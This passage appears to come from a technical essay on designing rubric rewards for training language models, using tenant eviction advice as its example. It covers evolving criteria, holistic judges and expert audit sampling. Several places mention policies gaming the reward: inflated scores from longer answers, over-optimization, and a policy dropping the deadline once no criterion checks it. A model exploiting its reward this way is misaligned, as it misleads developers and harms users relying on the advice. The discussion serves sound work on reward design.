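| Says a written answer must reach the court by the stated date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Condition |
| Doesn't say she can ignore the summons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Condition |
| Cites only statutes that exist | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rule |
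| Asks where she lives, or says where each rule applies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Criterion |
| Names a source of free legal help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Criterion |
| Recommends settling, or recommends fighting the case | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Criterion that accepts either with a sound reason |
| Puts the urgent step first and suits a frightened reader | Only vaguely | Partly | Yes | Partly | Rubric-free comparison |
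| Notices that the company suing her isn't the one on her lease | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expert review |

The deadline condition needs an exception for a tenant who has already filed her answer. False claims of a kind the rubric doesn't list need both a search-based check and expert review.

A developer can test most of these answers. If three lawyers draft lists separately and each includes points the others forgot, the combined list probably still has gaps. The developer should check agreement separately for each property, because experts may agree on most and disagree on a few. When Farrow and colleagues asked clinicians whether inserted errors mattered, the disagreement was concentrated in four of the 13 error types. To find out whether a judge can detect a property, the developer can delete it from a good reply and check whether the verdict changes.

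*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a method that helps determine whether strengths can replace each other. An expert compares pairs of replies, and each preference rules out all the weights that would reverse it. If no weights remain, a weighted sum can't reproduce the expert's choices. Suppose a lawyer prefers a reply with the deadline and a list of documents to one with the deadline and settlement advice. When neither reply has the deadline, she prefers the settlement advice, because an agreement could still save a tenant who is about to miss the date and lose. No fixed weights fit both choices, because documents would have to weigh more than settlement advice in the first and less in the second. The relative value of the two depends on whether the reply includes the deadline, which is a good reason to make the deadline a condition. Even when some weights fit the expert's choices,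 those weights still need a separate check for errors, according to the paper.

### Criteria that change during training

The sorting can change. Once a reviewer has read a reply that points out the mismatched company names, the lawyer can add the mismatch to the rubric for that question. Some researchers have automated this kind of revision.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with human-written rubrics and added criteria at every training step. For each prompt, they paired eight responses from the current policy with eight from either the original model or the previous step's policy. Another model, o3-mini, compared the responses in each pair and wrote weighted criteria for differences the rubric didn't cover. It then merged duplicates, which left about eight new criteria.

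They justify the method with a bound on the error in a training update. If the true reward is a weighted sum and the rubric leaves out some of its criteria, then

size of the error ≤ √(average of ‖∇log π‖²) × total weight of the missing criteria

where ‖∇log π‖ is the length of the gradient for one response. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the argument only works if the new criterion really belongs in the true reward, has the right weight, and gets correct verdicts from the judge. A model-written criterion may fail on all three counts.

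The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed model. The adjusted figure corrects for answer length. The last two columns come from policies trained on science prompts instead of general ones.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Adjusted for length (%) | Score on science rubrics | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
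|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Same, plus criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Same, plus criteria drawn from pairs (previous step's policy) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. On the science rubrics, these criteria did only slightly better than criteria drawn from single responses. The GPQA result is clearer evidence for using pairs, because its questions have known answers and criteria drawn from single responses lowered the score.

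One drawback of this method is that rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. Suppose a reply to the tenant earns 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. If the model adds a criterion worth 8 points that the reply doesn't meet, the same reply now gets 17/30, or 0.57. GRPO still works, because all responses to a prompt share the same rubric at each step, but the reward curve no longer measures progress. Rezaei and colleagues therefore evaluated every policy on fixed, human-written rubrics. Experts also lose control of what the policy learns. With 1,500 general prompts, three passes through the data and eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, the model writes about 36,000 criteria, which would take an expert 600 hours to read at one minute each.

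In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) kept part of the rubric permanent while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. For most questions, a language model wrote the permanent criteria from search results before training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read all eight responses to a question and proposed criteria for new strengths or faults. The system dropped any added criterion on which all eight responses scored the same, and kept at most five of the rest, those with the largest standard deviation in scores.

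In a small experiment, the researchers trained a model on one question, a request for a survey of a research field, with a single starting criterion. Some responses contained irrelevant Python code, which the criterion didn't prohibit. The changing rubric gained a penalty for the code, which then became less common. In the full system, removing the changing criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's average by 11.7 points on a slightly larger set of benchmarks, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on changing the criteria.

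Choosing criteria by their spread can make the reward unstable. A criterion that four of eight replies meet has a standard deviation of 0.5. If only one reply says the summons can be ignored, the criterion that penalizes this has a standard deviation of 0.33, and five trivial criteria with more spread could displace it. Similarly, once every reply states the deadline, an added criterion for the deadline has no spread and is dropped, and the policy could later stop mentioning the deadline without losing reward. Shao and colleagues saw something similar with citations. They stopped rewarding citation quality after 650 steps because it had levelled off, then resumed at step 3,350 because it had dropped. Anything essential should therefore stay in the permanent part of the rubric.

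Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, changed the criteria only before training. They argue that a reward must above all rank the best responses correctly. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives the highest-scoring tenth of the original responses 40% of the trained policy's output, and the lowest-scoring half only 8%. Mistakes among the top responses therefore do much more harm than mistakes lower down.

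One method starts with a rubric written by GPT-4.1 and a pool of answers from strong models. In each round, a judge scores the answers, and GPT-4.1 compares the two best and revises the rubric to separate them. For example, two tied answers about a patient with serious symptoms led to a criterion requiring urgent imaging. Four rounds with a varied pool raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 30.0 to 35.1 and its score on PRBench's finance questions from 26.9 to 30.2. The quality of the pool matters, since a single comparison between answers from a weaker model lowered the HealthBench score slightly, to 29.1.

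Even the refined rubrics gave a higher score to the better of two good answers, as judged by GPT-4.1, only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as mistakes. Over-optimization still occurred, though much later in training. The method's main drawback is that it can't correct for faults that appear only during training, such as the Python code. But rewards stay comparable throughout the run, and experts can review the criteria before the policy learns from them.

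For medical or legal advice, that seems the best trade. A model can keep proposing criteria during a run, but experts should approve them before the next run begins. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, each can reinforce the other's mistakes. They suggest scoring a fixed set of responses at intervals and calculating

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original scores

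Nobody has tested this measure yet. It also can't distinguish a rubric that has gone wrong from one that experts have corrected, so a large drift should prompt a review rather than an automatic reversal.

### Adding a judgement of the whole reply

A rubric-free comparison can catch a fault that nobody listed. Mahmoud and colleagues used one to discover that the policies their rubrics favoured wrote worse answers overall, at least according to their judge models. Such comparisons also suit qualities that are hard to phrase as yes-or-no questions. Shan and Shao describe how the developers of Step-Audio-R1.5, a model for spoken conversation, used rubrics for things like required content and remembering instructions, and preference comparisons for tone and naturalness. Mu and colleagues divided the work in a similar way when they added safety rules to a preference model.

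The case against holistic judges is that developers can't see why they prefer a reply, and that they have biases. Farrow and colleagues cite an experiment called FBI, in which researchers planted flaws in good answers and the judge models missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges matched experts about as well as experts match each other (macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81), but they were grading rubric criteria, so the result doesn't show that their overall preferences match those of experts. In Rezaei and colleagues' results, a rating without a rubric did worse than a human-written rubric on all four measures in the table.

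Preference models also need a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 5,000 of the policy's own responses and found that adding 5,000 from stronger models didn't make it any better at guiding the policy. They note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million examples, far more than anyone could collect for eviction advice.

These weaknesses matter less if the comparison is used only to monitor training, because the policy then gets no reward for exploiting them. A developer who wants to reward tone may still have to include the comparison in the reward. Comparing each of 16 replies with one reference reply, in both orders to cancel any preference for the reply shown first, takes 32 comparisons, fewer than the 112 to 320 verdicts a rubric needs.

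Giving the comparison a small weight doesn't always limit its influence. If every reply in a group has the same rubric score, only the comparison separates them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the comparison's weight. A developer who combines the two signals should therefore drop that division. They should also use a different judge for monitoring.

### How many answers experts should read

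All these checks rely on models, so experts should also read a random sample of the finished policy's answers. If a share p of all answers contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So if experts find no serious error in 300 answers, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no serious errors found, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

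If the experts do find errors, the limit rises:

| Serious errors in 300 answers | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

These are one-sided Clopper–Pearson limits, which *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* also uses for errors in automated comparisons. In that paper, 28 errors in 723 comparisons (3.9%) gave a limit of 5.7%, and 196 errors in 22,437 (0.87%) gave a limit of 1.02%. Both limits are corrected for calculating three at once. The limit is much closer to the observed rate in the larger sample.

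A limit of 1% may be too high, since it allows up to 100 seriously wrong answers a month if 10,000 tenants use the system. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a serious error. Requiring a perfect result also rejects some fairly good policies. A policy that makes a serious error in 0.5% of answers has only a 22% chance of producing 300 answers without one. The experts can also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%.

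The overall limit is not very informative about rare kinds of question. If 3% of questions concern eviction, a random sample of 300 contains about nine of them. Finding no errors in those nine answers shows only that the error rate for eviction questions is below 28%. A developer worried about evictions or suicidal crises should draw a separate sample for each.

The sample must come from the final policy, and its questions must not have been used to train the policy, revise the rubric or choose a checkpoint. Suppose a developer has five checkpoints, all with a true error rate of 1%, and audits each with a new sample of 300. Each checkpoint has a 5% chance of showing no errors, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 22%. Publishing only that result would make the policy look safer than it is. Training on the audited questions is worse, because the policy may learn to answer them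 well while still failing on similar ones. If an audit finds an error, the developer should use it to improve the rubric, but must then draw a new sample for the next audit.

### Costs, and who should revise the criteria

Having an expert read 300 answers costs $3,000 at the $10 per answer assumed earlier, or $6,000 with two experts. That is about what LexRubric paid for the rubrics for 34 questions, so even a developer who can't pay experts to write every rubric can afford an audit before each release. Changing the criteria during training costs more than it may seem. Shao and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps with 32 questions per step, so their system had to generate new criteria about 128,000 times.

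Cheaper models can do some of this work. When Shao and colleagues replaced both the judge and the criteria writer with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, the policy's average score after 1,000 steps was only 1.3 points lower. But advice carries more risk than research reports, and a small model may not detect that a new criterion misstates the law.

Farrow and colleagues cite research that found model-written rubrics broad but imprecise, and human-written ones reliable but rigid. That supports the earlier suggestion that a model propose lines for the eviction rubric and a lawyer check them. But the lawyer shouldn't decide everything alone. Shan and Shao point out that a rubric can make one institution's values look like an objective standard, and they want the people affected to help write the criteria and to have a formal way to challenge them. A lawyer who represents landlords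 and one who represents tenants may well disagree about when a tenant should settle. Tenants who have been through an eviction may know which instructions they found impossible to follow.

The people who train the policy shouldn't have the final say over the rubric or the audit sample, since an easier rubric would make their results look better. Each criterion should have a recorded author, source and review date. If a criterion proves dangerous during a run, for example because it rewards an outdated deadline, the developer should stop the run and correct the criterion. Less urgent changes can wait for the next run.
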